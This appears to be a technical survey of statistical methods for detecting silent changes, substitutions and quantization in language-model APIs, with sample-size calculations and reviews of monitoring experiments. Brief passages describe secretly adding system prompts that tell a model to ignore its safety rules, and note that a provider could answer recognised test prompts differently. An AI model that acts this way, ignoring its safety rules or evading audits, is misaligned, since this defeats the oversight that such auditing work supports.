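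p is the pass rate, so p(1 − p) is 0.16, the variance of a single score. The 1.96 is the threshold of the test, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that raises the power from 50% to 80%. The formula reduces to about 2.5/d². Detecting a fall of 5 percentage points takes about 1,000 scores on each side, a fall of 2 points about 6,300, and a fall of 1 point about 25,000. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the same kind of approximation to work out how many test items a comparison needs.

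A fixed prompt set can reduce these numbers, because differences in difficulty between prompts no longer add noise. Suppose three quarters of the prompts always pass and the rest pass 20% of the time. The overall pass rate is still 80%, but the variance of scores around their own prompt's pass rate averages only 0.04. If the observer sends every prompt equally often, about 250 scores on each side of the change are enough to detect a 5-point fall.

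That result applies only to those prompts. To draw a conclusion about prompts in general, the observer has to treat repeated answers to one prompt as related because, according to *evalci*, counting them as independent understates the standard error. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Tripling the number of questions would have had about the same effect.

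### Unknown dates, recent changes and correlated days

An observer who has to search for the date of the change needs more data. With 15% trimming, the sup-F threshold is 8.68, and its square root, 2.95, replaces 1.96 in the formula. This increases the amount of data needed by about 80%, and correlation between days increases it further.

| Fall in pass rate | Known date | Unknown date, change in the middle | Unknown date, daily correlation of 0.5 |
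|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,000 | 1,800 | 5,500 |
| 2 points | 6,300 | 11,500 | 34,000 |
| 1 point | 25,000 | 46,000 | 138,000 |

The figures are the number of scores needed on each side of the change. When the date of the change is unknown, they slightly overstate how many are needed, because they count an alarm only if it falls on the true date. At 200 prompts a day, flagging a 1-point fall at an unknown date would take about 230 days of scores before the change and 230 after it, even if each day's scores were independent of other days' scores.

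If only 15% of the series comes after the change, the observer needs about twice as many scores in total as for a change in the middle. A longer history before the change helps only up to a point, because it removes uncertainty about the old pass rate but not the new one. Even with an unlimited history and a known change date, a 5-point fall must last about two and a half days at 200 prompts a day to have an 80% chance of triggering an alarm. A 2-point fall must last 16 days, and a 1-point fall 63 days.

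Sending more prompts each day shortens these periods only if the noise comes from individual answers. Suppose server load moves the whole day's pass rate up or down by about 1 point, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring days. The observer would need 47 days on each side to detect a 1-point fall at a known date, however many prompts they sent.

### When only some requests change

A provider can send a share of requests to another model to save money or, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out, to relieve an overloaded one. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe the resulting outputs as a mixture. If P is the distribution of the original model's outputs, R that of the other model's, and s the share of requests sent to the other model, the observer receives outputs from

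Q = (1 − s) · P + s · R

If another model answers a share s of requests, the average score moves by only s times the difference between the two models, and the required sample grows by a factor of 1/s². Suppose the original model passes 80% of prompts and the other passes 70%. If the other model answers every request, about 250 scores on each side of the change are enough. At a share of 16%, which a real routing fault has reached, the pass rate falls by 1.6 points and the required sample grows 39-fold, to about 9,800 scores on each side. At a share of 1%, it grows 10,000-fold, to 2.5 million.

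The same square law can also apply to tests that compare whole distributions. Boniece, Horváth and Trapani (2025), in *Sequential monitoring for distributional changepoints using degenerate U-statistics*, compare new data with a baseline by energy distance, which measures how much further apart observations from different samples are than observations from the same sample. Their proof that the method detects a partial change requires the baseline size times s² to be large.

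The observer needs far fewer requests if single responses can reveal the other model. Suppose half of the other model's responses have some feature that only 1% of the original's have, and the observer knows both rates. Counting responses with that feature gives an 80% chance of an alarm after about 33 requests if the other model answers 16% of them, and after about 3,000 if it answers 1%. Zhang and colleagues show that the number of requests needed for such a count grows roughly with 1/s, where s is the other model's share, when responses with the feature are common enough. In the example, this holds only down to a share of about 2%. Below that, most responses with the feature come from the original model, and the number of requests needed grows with 1/s² again.

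Zhang and colleagues asked models for random numbers and strings, which each model produces with characteristic biases. When 30% of requests went to another model, their method raised an alarm 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false alarms. These figures cover only pairs of models whose responses differed enough for the method to tell them apart.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, uses ordinary prompts but requires a local copy of the original model. It measures how improbable each response is under that model, adjusts for the sampling temperature, and counts the responses that remain very improbable. With 200 requests and 10% of responses coming from the main substitute, power was 33%, 69%, 89% and 100% in four settings. At a 5% share, power ranged from 0% to 96% depending on the substitute and the setting. With default sampling and long answers, the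 test missed one older model, served from its developer's own platform, at a 10% share even with 400 requests. With a fixed temperature and answers of at most 30 tokens, power against the same model was 71%.

Two whole-distribution tests had no power at a 10% share in the same paper's short-response settings. One was a version of the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which ranks each response among 100 from a reference model. The comparison was harder than monitoring a single endpoint because the thresholds had to tolerate any legitimate choice of temperature, penalties or system prompt. Someone who compares an endpoint with its own past responses can use a lower threshold, but has no local copy of a closed model with which to measure surprise.

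Testing accounts separately can also help if the provider assigns whole accounts, rather than single requests, to the other model. Scores from an affected account then fall by the full 10 points. At a share of 16%, an observer with one account has an 84% chance of seeing no change. Twenty customers who tested their accounts separately, with a Bonferroni correction, would need about 5,700 scores in total on each side, compared with 9,800 if they pooled the scores. At a share of 1%, 200 customers would need about 130,000 scores in total instead of 2.5 million. If the provider routes each request at random, every account has the same diluted change, and testing them separately only reduces power.

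### Rare triggers and blind scores

Some changes appear only with particular prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers a new behaviour, the observer needs about 30,000 varied prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since 0.9999 to the power of 30,000 is about 5%. A fixed set of 200 randomly chosen prompts has only a 2% chance of containing a trigger, however often the observer sends it.

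Seeing a behaviour once is enough to flag a change only if the observer recognises it and knows that the old model never did it. If an update doubles the rate of an existing behaviour from one prompt in 10,000 to two, the observer needs about 235,000 prompts before the update and another 235,000 after it to tell the rates apart.

A test cannot detect a change that leaves the distribution of the chosen score unaltered, however large the sample. An update that makes a model recommend its provider's products will not affect a score that only counts words, so a test on that score will raise an alarm no more often than if nothing had changed. Adding scores reduces this risk but requires more data. With ten scores and a Bonferroni correction, the observer needs about 70% more data to detect a given change in any one of them. An embedding of the whole answer captures more kinds of change, but a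 test based on it still misses differences that the embedding does not represent.

### Why a daily test raises false alarms

The calculations so far assume a single test. If an observer runs an independent 5% test every day on an unchanged endpoint, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Rerunning a break test on a growing series produces false alarms more slowly, because consecutive runs share most of their data. But Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) point out in *Monitoring Structural Change* that repeated testing of this kind will eventually signal a nonexistent break with probability one.

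Splitting the 5% over a year of daily tests would control false alarms, but each test would need about 2.8 times as many scores for the same power. It would also treat each day separately, so it could miss a small, lasting change that becomes visible only as evidence accumulates.

### Boundaries around a baseline

Chu and colleagues proposed monitoring procedures that an observer can check after every new score. The observer first collects m baseline scores during a period assumed to be stable, and then keeps a running total of how far each new score lies above or below the baseline average. One simple rule raises an alarm after k new scores if the total, ignoring its sign, exceeds

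2.24 · σ · √m · (1 + k/m)

where σ is the standard deviation of a score. The boundary rises over time to allow for the wandering of the total and for the error in the baseline average, which every new term repeats. If nothing changes, the chance that the total ever crosses it is about 5% for a large baseline, even if monitoring never ends.

With 90 days of baseline data at 200 prompts a day, a 4-point fall on the first day of monitoring would trigger an alarm after about 18 days, and a 2-point fall after about 45. A fall of less than about 0.7 points might never trigger one, because the uncertainty in the baseline average is too large. A longer baseline reduces that uncertainty, but longer monitoring does not.

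Late changes also take longer to detect. If the endpoint is stable for a year before the 4-point fall, the alarm takes about 91 days instead of 18, because the boundary has risen and a year of normal scores dilutes the new ones. A Page-type monitor reduces the dilution by computing the running total from every possible starting point. Boniece and colleagues develop both kinds of monitor for whole distributions. Their theory assumes independent observations and a baseline that contains no change. Correlated scores are less of a problem for a monitor of averages if σ² is the long-run variance, which the observer has to estimate from the baseline.

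### CUSUM and average run length

Classical industrial monitoring instead controls the average run length, the average time until the first false alarm. *Nonparametric sequential change-point detection for multivariate time series* (2020) notes that such methods generally raise a false alarm sooner or later. An average run length of one year is a much weaker guarantee than a 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. If false alarms come at random once a year on average, the chance of at least one in any given year is 63%.

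In return, the observer gets a delay that does not grow with the age of the monitor. The best-known method is Page's CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. For each answer it computes L, the probability of that result after the change divided by its probability before, and updates

M_new = L · max(M_old, 1)

Suppose the observer wants to detect a fall in the pass rate from 80% to 70%. Each pass multiplies M by 0.70/0.80, or 0.875, and each failure multiplies it by 0.30/0.20, or 1.5. Before the change, these multipliers average exactly 1. After it, failures are more common, and M grows by about 2.9% per answer. The maximum resets M to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so a long period of good scores does not delay the next alarm.

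An alarm threshold of 73,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 73,000 answers, or one year at 200 answers a day. The 10-point fall then triggers an alarm after about 400 answers, or two days. Extending the average run length to ten years adds only about 80 answers to this delay, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the threshold. Small changes still take much longer to detect, with a fall from 80% to 79% taking about 180 days when L is tuned to the right size of change.

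### E-values and e-detectors

This form of CUSUM requires the observer to know the old pass rate. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) generalises it to cases where the observer knows much less. It uses e-values, which are never negative and average at most 1 when nothing has changed. In that case, an e-value therefore has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more.

A series of e-values works like the imaginary money in weighted conformal monitoring. If each e-value averages at most 1 given all the earlier ones, the observer can multiply them, and the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. *E-values* (2019) calls such e-values sequential. Independent e-values are always sequential.

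An e-detector starts a new product with every observation, so one always begins close to the change, and uses either their sum or the largest one. An alarm threshold of 1/α guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α. This guarantee holds exactly for any sample size and does not require independent or identically distributed scores. Shin and colleagues apply the method to the winning margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, assuming only that the margins are bounded and average at most −1 points before any improvement. It flags an improvement during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

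The observer still has to define normal behaviour. For an API, this could be an expected pass rate of at least 80% at every step, given all earlier scores. If busy servers sometimes reduce the rate to 77%, the endpoint breaks this condition without any update, and the guarantee no longer applies. Lowering the floor to 77% restores the guarantee but slows detection. With an average run length of one year, the delay in detecting a lasting fall to 75% rises from about 8 days to about 50.

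An e-detector can also limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5% if the starting weights of its products add up to no more than 1. Products that start later then get smaller weights, so the delay in detecting a change typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale is the unweighted form of conformal monitoring and does not require the observer to specify a normal pass rate. It converts each new score's rank among all scores so far to a p-value. If the scores are exchangeable, these p-values are independent (with random tie-breaking for pass-or-fail scores). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives a simple bet that multiplies the observer's money by (1 − λp)/(1 − λ/2) for each p-value p, where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the stake.

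An alarm set to go off when the money reaches 20 times its starting amount again has at most a 5% chance of ever being raised falsely, however many scores are tested. Serial dependence between scores breaks this guarantee, so a run of busy days can trigger an alarm. New scores also join the comparison group, so after a change the group gradually fills with scores from the changed model. Later scores then look normal and evidence stops accumulating, so a small change soon after monitoring starts may never trigger an alarm.

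The p-values are independent because this comparison group keeps growing. According to the textbook, they become dependent if the observer compares every new score with the same fixed group instead.

### Does Stability Monitor control false alarms?

Stability Monitor, built by Leshin and colleagues, uses a fixed baseline of this kind. The baseline is a fingerprint consisting of the answers to 800 short requests. Every few hours the system collects a new fingerprint of the same size, compares it with the baseline by energy distance and computes a p-value with a permutation test. It uses e-values to combine all the p-values since the baseline was set. If the combined evidence passes a threshold, the system declares a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

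If the answers are exchangeable, each p-value can be valid on its own, but the p-values are not independent because they all use the same baseline. Suppose an endpoint's true pass rate is 80% and the baseline happens to score 77%. Every later fingerprint will tend to score higher than the baseline. Multiplying the resulting e-values counts the same sampling error repeatedly.

The paper does not specify how the system combines its e-values. It cites *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), which covers both multiplying and averaging them. Multiplying requires sequential e-values. Those computed from a shared baseline generally aren't sequential, because a run of small p-values suggests that the baseline is unusual and makes another small p-value more likely.

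For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose each fingerprint is a single average with normally distributed error, and each p-value is converted to an e-value with the common formula 1/(2√p), so that a p-value of 0.01 becomes 5. If the baseline is two standard errors from the truth, the product of the e-values reaches 20 after about nine comparisons, or within two days at one comparison every four hours. If the baseline is more than 1.4 standard errors off, the product tends to grow and will eventually exceed any threshold. About 16% of baselines are that far off, so the long-run false-alarm rate would be at least 16% instead of the intended 5%. If the fingerprint adds up many independent prompts, the figure is about 18%.

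In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result for Fisher's method, which combines p-values differently, by adding up their logarithms. When the new observations outnumber the shared reference sample three to one, a nominal 5% test has a false-alarm rate of 20.5% in large samples, and the rate approaches 50% as the ratio grows. They also derive a correction, but it applies to a single combined test, not to continuous monitoring.

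The p-values may also be flawed. Leshin and colleagues define the p-value as the fraction of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the observed one. Unless the program also counts the original arrangement, the p-value can be zero, which the formula above would turn into infinite evidence. With 999 shuffles, an unchanged endpoint would produce a p-value of zero about once in 1,000 comparisons, or roughly twice a year at six comparisons a day.

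The published description of Stability Monitor is not enough to guarantee a false-alarm rate. Resetting the baseline does not solve this problem, because the fingerprint that triggers a false alarm is often unusual itself and then becomes the next baseline. Still, this does not establish that Stability Monitor raises too many false alarms in practice. In its validation runs it raised none before the deliberate changes, though it had collected only a few fingerprints by then.

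One change to the design that would help is to give each comparison a fixed weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and sum the weighted e-values. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* proves that this keeps the chance of the sum ever reaching 20 at or below 5%, however the e-values depend on each other. But the method is slow. With 999 shuffles, the smallest valid p-value is 0.001. The formula 1/(2√p) converts that to an e-value of only 15.8, so the weighted sum could never reach 20. Using 0.15/p^0.85 instead gives larger e-values for small p-values, up to 53, but comparisons after the change would still need to carry more than a third of the total weight for the sum to reach 20.

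The system could also compare each new fingerprint with all the earlier ones pooled, as a conformal test martingale does. Or it could collect a separate baseline sample for each comparison before monitoring starts. This makes the p-values independent if the answers are independent, but it doubles the number of requests.

The simplest improvement is to increase the baseline from 800 to 8,000 requests. In the single-average calculation, this reduces the share of baselines that make a false alarm inevitable from 16% to less than 1%. Some dependence remains, so the 5% limit is still not guaranteed, and each baseline reset would require 7,200 extra requests.

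## Experiments with deliberate changes to known models

When researchers run a model on their own machines, they can alter it deliberately and know exactly what changed and when. They can then measure how often a method detects a change and how often it raises a false alarm. The experiments below compare outputs from before and after a change, and none used a break test, so for break tests they mainly show which prompts and scores make a change visible.

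### The earlier standard

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) frames the problem as testing whether two endpoints, or one endpoint at two times, give the same distribution of responses to a set of prompts. Most later work adopted this framing. The test collects several responses to each prompt from both sides and compares them by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts differ. It uses these distances to compute the maximum mean discrepancy, which is large when responses from the same side resemble each other more than responses from opposite sides do. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

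The test needs only text and doesn't require a copy of the model, but it uses a lot of text. The version that later researchers used for comparison has 25 prompts with responses of up to 50 tokens. Comparing ten responses per prompt with ten others takes about 29,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens.

### Small changes in graded steps

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to find the smallest change a method can detect. It makes 58 altered versions of a model, or variants, in five ways:

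- ordinary fine-tuning on 1 to 512 conversations, one per training step
- fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights and trains small add-on matrices
- pruning the smallest weights, which means setting them to zero
- pruning weights at random
- adding random noise to every weight

The benchmark covers 290 variants of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Pruning removes anywhere from about 0.1% of a model's weights to all of them. The fine-tuning uses real conversations between users and GPT-4, and is hard to notice because these conversations resemble the models' usual output.

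Their own method, log probability tracking, sends a one-letter prompt ("x") and asks for a single token of output, together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. If a token is missing from one response's list, it gets the lowest value on that list. The method averages each token's log probability over the responses on each side and computes

S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i − b̄_i|

where ā_i and b̄_i are the averages for token i before and after, and n is the number of tokens seen. A permutation test on the pooled responses turns S into a p-value.

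The researchers compared this method with Model Equality Testing and with a small benchmark of 100 multiple-choice questions in abstract algebra. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a changed model gives a larger test statistic than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. All three methods used ten responses per prompt in each of the two samples being compared.

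| Method | Average AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the averages alone don't establish that log probabilities detect more than the algebra questions do. The difference in cost is enormous in any case. The methods' detection performance differed more on pruned models. To reach an AUC of 0.9, Model Equality Testing needed half the weights to be missing and the algebra questions needed about one in sixteen, while log probability tracking needed at most one in 1,024.

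The yearly costs assume one request per prompt per hour at GPT-4.1 prices. At that rate, an observer needs ten hours to collect the ten new responses for one test. Collecting ten new responses every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

An average AUC also depends on how many easy variants the benchmark contains. A method that separated 83% of the variants perfectly and guessed on the rest would average 0.915. AUC is calculated from the ranking of the raw statistic, without a threshold, so these results do not show whether the permutation test keeps its false-alarm rate at 5%.

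### Why LoRA changes are harder to see

All three methods had trouble with LoRA. Chauvin and colleagues explain this by the size of the updates. In the smallest model, they measured how far fine-tuning moved the weights from their original values:

| Training steps | LoRA | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000043 | 0.000013 |
| 16 | 0.000000095 | 0.00013 |
| 256 | 0.000014 | 0.0035 |

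After 256 steps, LoRA had moved the weights about as far as ordinary fine-tuning did in one. The researchers attribute this to the low rank of LoRA's updates. The rank here was 8, so every change to a weight matrix is a combination of eight patterns, and the best rank-8 approximation of a full update is always smaller than the update itself.

That argument is correct but explains only a small part of the gap. A weight matrix in this model has a rank of at most 896, so the eight strongest patterns carry at least 8/896 of the sum of squares. The best approximation therefore keeps at least √(8/896), or 9%, of the full update's size. Low rank alone can shrink an update about 11-fold, but the LoRA update was 3,000 times smaller after one step.

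Much of the rest probably comes from how the researchers trained the models. They applied LoRA only to the attention layers and used the same very low learning rate (0.000001) as for ordinary fine-tuning. The change LoRA adds to the weights also starts at zero, so its first steps are tiny. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* used LoRA with a learning rate 100 times higher and detected the change within one pass through 500 training examples. LoRA updates made at ordinary settings may therefore be easier to detect than TinyChange suggests.

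### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Log probability tracking doesn't work on endpoints that return only text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues recover much of its sensitivity with a method called B3IT. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where the two most likely first tokens are nearly tied.

The case of two tokens shows why this helps. Let d be the gap between their logits and T the temperature. The more likely token then has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)). If an update shifts the gap by a small amount δ, p changes by about p(1 − p)δ/T. The variance of a single answer is p(1 − p), so the squared signal-to-noise ratio per answer is

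SNR² = [p(1 − p) · δ/T]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p) · δ²/T²

With an exact tie, p is one half and the ratio is δ²/(4T²), which grows without limit as the temperature falls. If there is any gap, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly like e^(−d/T), much faster than 1/T² grows, so the ratio falls to zero. The researchers proved the same result for a whole vocabulary and call it a phase transition. At very low temperatures, a prompt is either extremely sensitive to small changes in the weights or almost useless for detecting them.

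Suppose an update shifts the gap between two tokens' logits by 0.01. If the tokens were tied before the update, an observer who knows the old probabilities exactly needs about 314,000 answers at temperature 1 for an 80% chance of detecting the shift with a test at the 5% significance level. At temperature 0.01, the observer needs only a little over 30. If the gap was 0.1 before the update, the observer needs more than 100,000 answers even at temperature 0.01, and no realistic number is enough at 0.001.

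Low temperature may also explain why the algebra questions beat Model Equality Testing in the first study. The researchers asked the algebra questions at temperature 0.1, while the responses for Model Equality Testing were generated at temperature 1.

Exact ties between real numbers should almost never occur, but computers round and the order of additions varies with server load, so border inputs are easy to find. The observer sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. In the laboratory, 20,000 prompts per model gave between 105 and 1,182 border inputs, or one for roughly every 50 to 570 requests. Leshin and colleagues point out that the observer may need to repeat this search after every detected change, because the old ties may be gone. Their Stability Monitor avoids this by using the same prompts throughout.

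The researchers tested B3IT on TinyChange variants of nine models with up to 9 billion parameters. With five border inputs and three new answers to each, it reached an AUC of 0.9 at a yearly cost of $2.20. They also reran Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, where it reached 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 at $67. After a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, B3IT still had an AUC of 0.87. Log probability tracking did somewhat better overall. (The $2.20 pays for all 15 requests every hour, so it isn't directly comparable with the $0.14 in the earlier study, and the two studies used different models.)

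On these results, newer methods have largely superseded Model Equality Testing for monitoring small changes. Where an endpoint returns log probabilities, log probability tracking is more sensitive and about a thousand times cheaper. Where it returns only text, B3IT achieves about the same AUC at one thirtieth of the cost. Model Equality Testing still has the advantage of using up to 50 tokens. The newer methods use only the first token, so they would miss an update that shortens answers without changing how they begin.

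### Three answers are too few for one prompt

The theory behind B3IT suggests a very strict test. The observer compares the set of tokens that appear in 50 reference answers with the set that appear in the new ones, and raises an alarm if the sets differ at all. If an update breaks the tie between the two tokens, one of them stops appearing, which triggers the alarm.

With only three new answers, a token can also disappear by chance. Suppose two tokens are exactly tied and nothing has changed. The 50 reference answers almost certainly include both. The three new answers are all the same with probability

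2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4

so the test gives a false alarm 25% of the time. With three tied tokens the rate is 78%, because three answers show all three tokens only 6 times in 27. An alarm whenever any of five two-way ties fails the test would be false 76% of the time. A single two-way tie needs six new answers to bring the rate below 5%.

In their experiments, the researchers instead averaged the total variation distance over prompts. For each prompt, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in token shares between the reference and the new answers. If the reference is split evenly between two tokens, three identical answers give a distance of 1/2 and a two-to-one split gives 1/6. The average over five prompts is high only when most of the prompts each give three identical answers.

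This works much better. Suppose the observer raises an alarm when at least four of the five prompts give three identical answers. If nothing has changed, this happens with probability

5 × (1/4)⁴ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁵ = 16/1,024

or 1.6%. An update that breaks four or five of the ties always triggers the alarm. One that breaks three has a 44% chance of doing so, and one that breaks a single tie only 5%. Checking every hour with this rule would still produce about 137 false alarms a year, so an observer would need a stricter threshold or one of the methods for continuous monitoring.

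### Lower precision

TinyChange does not include quantization, but other experiments do. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, by Cai and colleagues, compared several detection methods and found that a classifier trained to recognise models by their writing could not identify quantized versions. Asking a model to name itself also did not distinguish between its sizes, versions or precisions.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* introduced a test for observers who have a local copy of the original model. The observer sends each prompt once to the API and 100 times to the local copy. Each response gets a score based on how the local model ranks its tokens. The most likely next token has rank 1, the second most likely rank 2, and so on, and the score is the average logarithm of these ranks. The test then finds where the API's response falls among the 100 local ones.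 If the models are the same, these positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A Cramér–von Mises test checks whether they are:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i)]²

Here n is the number of prompts and r_(i) is the i-th smallest position. A large ω² means the positions are unevenly spread.

For each of three open models, the researchers replaced between zero and 100% of the responses with responses from a quantized version and averaged statistical power over that range. They compared the rank test with Model Equality Testing and with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test used the same scores as the rank test but pooled them across prompts. They allowed each method 100 API requests.

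| Quantized model | Rank test | Model Equality Testing | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and no ability to detect changes would score 0.05. The rank test scored about the same on 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, so it could not detect them, and no other method detected them reliably.

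A test can sometimes detect an 8-bit update. When Leshin and colleagues switched a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 16-bit to 8-bit weights, Stability Monitor flagged a change at its next check. Each check uses 800 requests, compared with 100 in the other experiment, which probably helped, but the two experiments also used different models and may have quantized them differently. Stability Monitor also flagged a change at the next check when the researchers served unchanged weights with different software.

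### Replacing the whole model

Whole-model replacement is much easier to detect. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models and could charge for an expensive model while serving a cheap one. The experiment covered 16 models, including large commercial ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

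They asked each model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have consistent preferences in such choices, and these differ from model to model. The reference for each model consists of 1,000 answers to each of five prompts, and an audit collects 50 new answers to each, or 250 in total. A chi-squared test for each prompt compares how often each option appears. The audit then combines the five p-values with the Cauchy combination test:

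C = (1/5) Σ_j tan[π(1/2 − p_j)], with combined p-value 1/2 − arctan(C)/π

The tangent makes very small p-values dominate. If one prompt gives p = 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005. An audit can therefore succeed even if only one prompt distinguishes the two models.

The researchers tried all 240 ways of substituting one model for another and repeated each audit 1,000 times. For most substitutions, the average p-value was between 0.001 and 0.0001. The hardest to detect was the substitution of Tencent's Hy3 for GLM-5.3, with an average of about 0.005. For four models, they also measured the share of correct decisions, counting both kinds of error. With ten answers per prompt, that share was 98% for DeepSeek Flash and 92% for GLM-5.3, and with 50 answers it exceeded 99.5% for all four. An audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

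The share of correct decisions gives little information about false alarms because it averages over 16 cases, only one of which involves the right model. If the audit caught every substitute, it could give false alarms 8% of the time and still score 99.5%.

The researchers simulated relays that swap only some requests by mixing the stored answers of two models, then estimated the share that came from the substitute. When the true share was one half, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt and 3 with 200. Real errors would be somewhat larger, because the researchers treated the stored reference answers as if they gave the models' exact probabilities.

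### Changes to instructions and settings

In the rank test experiments, the researchers also secretly added system prompts that tell a model to ignore its safety rules. The rank test's average power to detect these prompts was 0.86 to 0.90, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for Model Equality Testing.

Tests can also detect the effects of subtler instructions. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 write 3,000 imaginary book reviews. For a second set, they added a system instruction that described the model as the saddest ever, preceded by an order to ignore that description. The reviews still looked normal, but their average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.42. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a p-value far below one in a billion. Sentiment also fell, to 0.48, when the instruction described the happiest model ever, so the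 test detected a change but did not show what the instruction was for.

The smallest change in Stability Monitor's validation was a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The system needed 18 fingerprints to flag it, or 14,400 requests over 18 hours. With two tokens whose logits are 2 and 1, this reduction raises the probability of the first only from 81% to 84%. If the date of the change were known, detecting that difference would take about 1,900 answers from before the change and as many from after it. Log probability tracking would never detect it, because APIs return log probabilities calculated at temperature 1. B3IT would not detect it either, because it sets the temperature itself.

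Leshin and colleagues report one outcome for each of their five kinds of change, with no further alarms after the detection. This shows that the system can detect such changes, but one outcome per kind is too few to estimate how often it would.

Miao and colleagues tested whether their audit would reject an unchanged model when its settings changed. They tried up to 26 configurations on each of four models, with 100 audits per configuration. With minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits. Some of the same changes often made the other three models fail. DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of audits when asked for a particular style or format. Yet both Claude and DeepSeek passed every audit under some configurations in a group of drastic changes, which included very restricted sampling and a long irrelevant context.

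A rejection caused by a new system prompt is a false positive for a customer testing whether a relay has swapped the weights, but a correct detection for someone watching for silent updates, since the outputs for the same prompt and settings have changed.

### Conditions missing from the laboratory

All of these experiments give the same prompts, or the same kinds of prompt, to both versions of a model. They contain no input shift, so they cannot show how a method would perform on live traffic.

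Most of these experiments also lack slow dependence between scores. For TinyChange, the researchers imitated a busy server by mixing their prompts with other people's, but they stored thousands of answers and drew from them at random for each test, which removes any correlation between neighbouring answers. On a real endpoint, three requests sent within a second may reach the same server under the same load. If half the time this made all three answers to a border input identical, the chance of three identical answers would rise from 25% to 62.5%, and the false-alarm rate of the five-prompt rule would rise from 1.6% to 38%. Spreading the three requests over the day would reduce this risk, but not the risk from changes that last for weeks.

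All the small weight edits were made to small models. TinyChange variants have at most 9 billion parameters, and Stability Monitor's quantized model has 14 billion. The largest commercial models appear only in the relay study, which replaced them entirely or changed their settings. A fine-tuning step may shift the first token more or less in a very large model than in a small one, but these results do not show which. A provider could also recognise test prompts and answer them differently from ordinary requests.

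### Prompt, score or test

No experiment varied the prompt, the score and the test one at a time, but several comparisons hold some of them fixed.

Dima and colleagues applied one test, Kolmogorov–Smirnov, to many scores computed from the same texts. They mixed fictional reviews, news stories and tweets from two old OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and asked how small a difference in the mixture each score could reveal. With 11,000 texts on each side, these are the percentages of mixture pairs the test told apart:

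| Score | 10-point difference | 5-point difference | 3-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Sentiment | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Variety of vocabulary | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Share of long words | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ease of reading | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A simple formula accounts for this pattern. If D is the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions for some score, a difference of δ in the mixture produces a gap of only δ · D. With n texts on each side, the 5% threshold is about 1.36 · √(2/n), or 0.018 for 11,000 texts. A 3-point difference exceeds this only if D is at least 0.61, so the two models must differ greatly on that score. With 22,000 texts the threshold is 0.013, which a 1-point difference cannot be expected to reach on any score, because D is never more than 1. In the study, the test failed to detect a 1-point difference with any of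 the scores.

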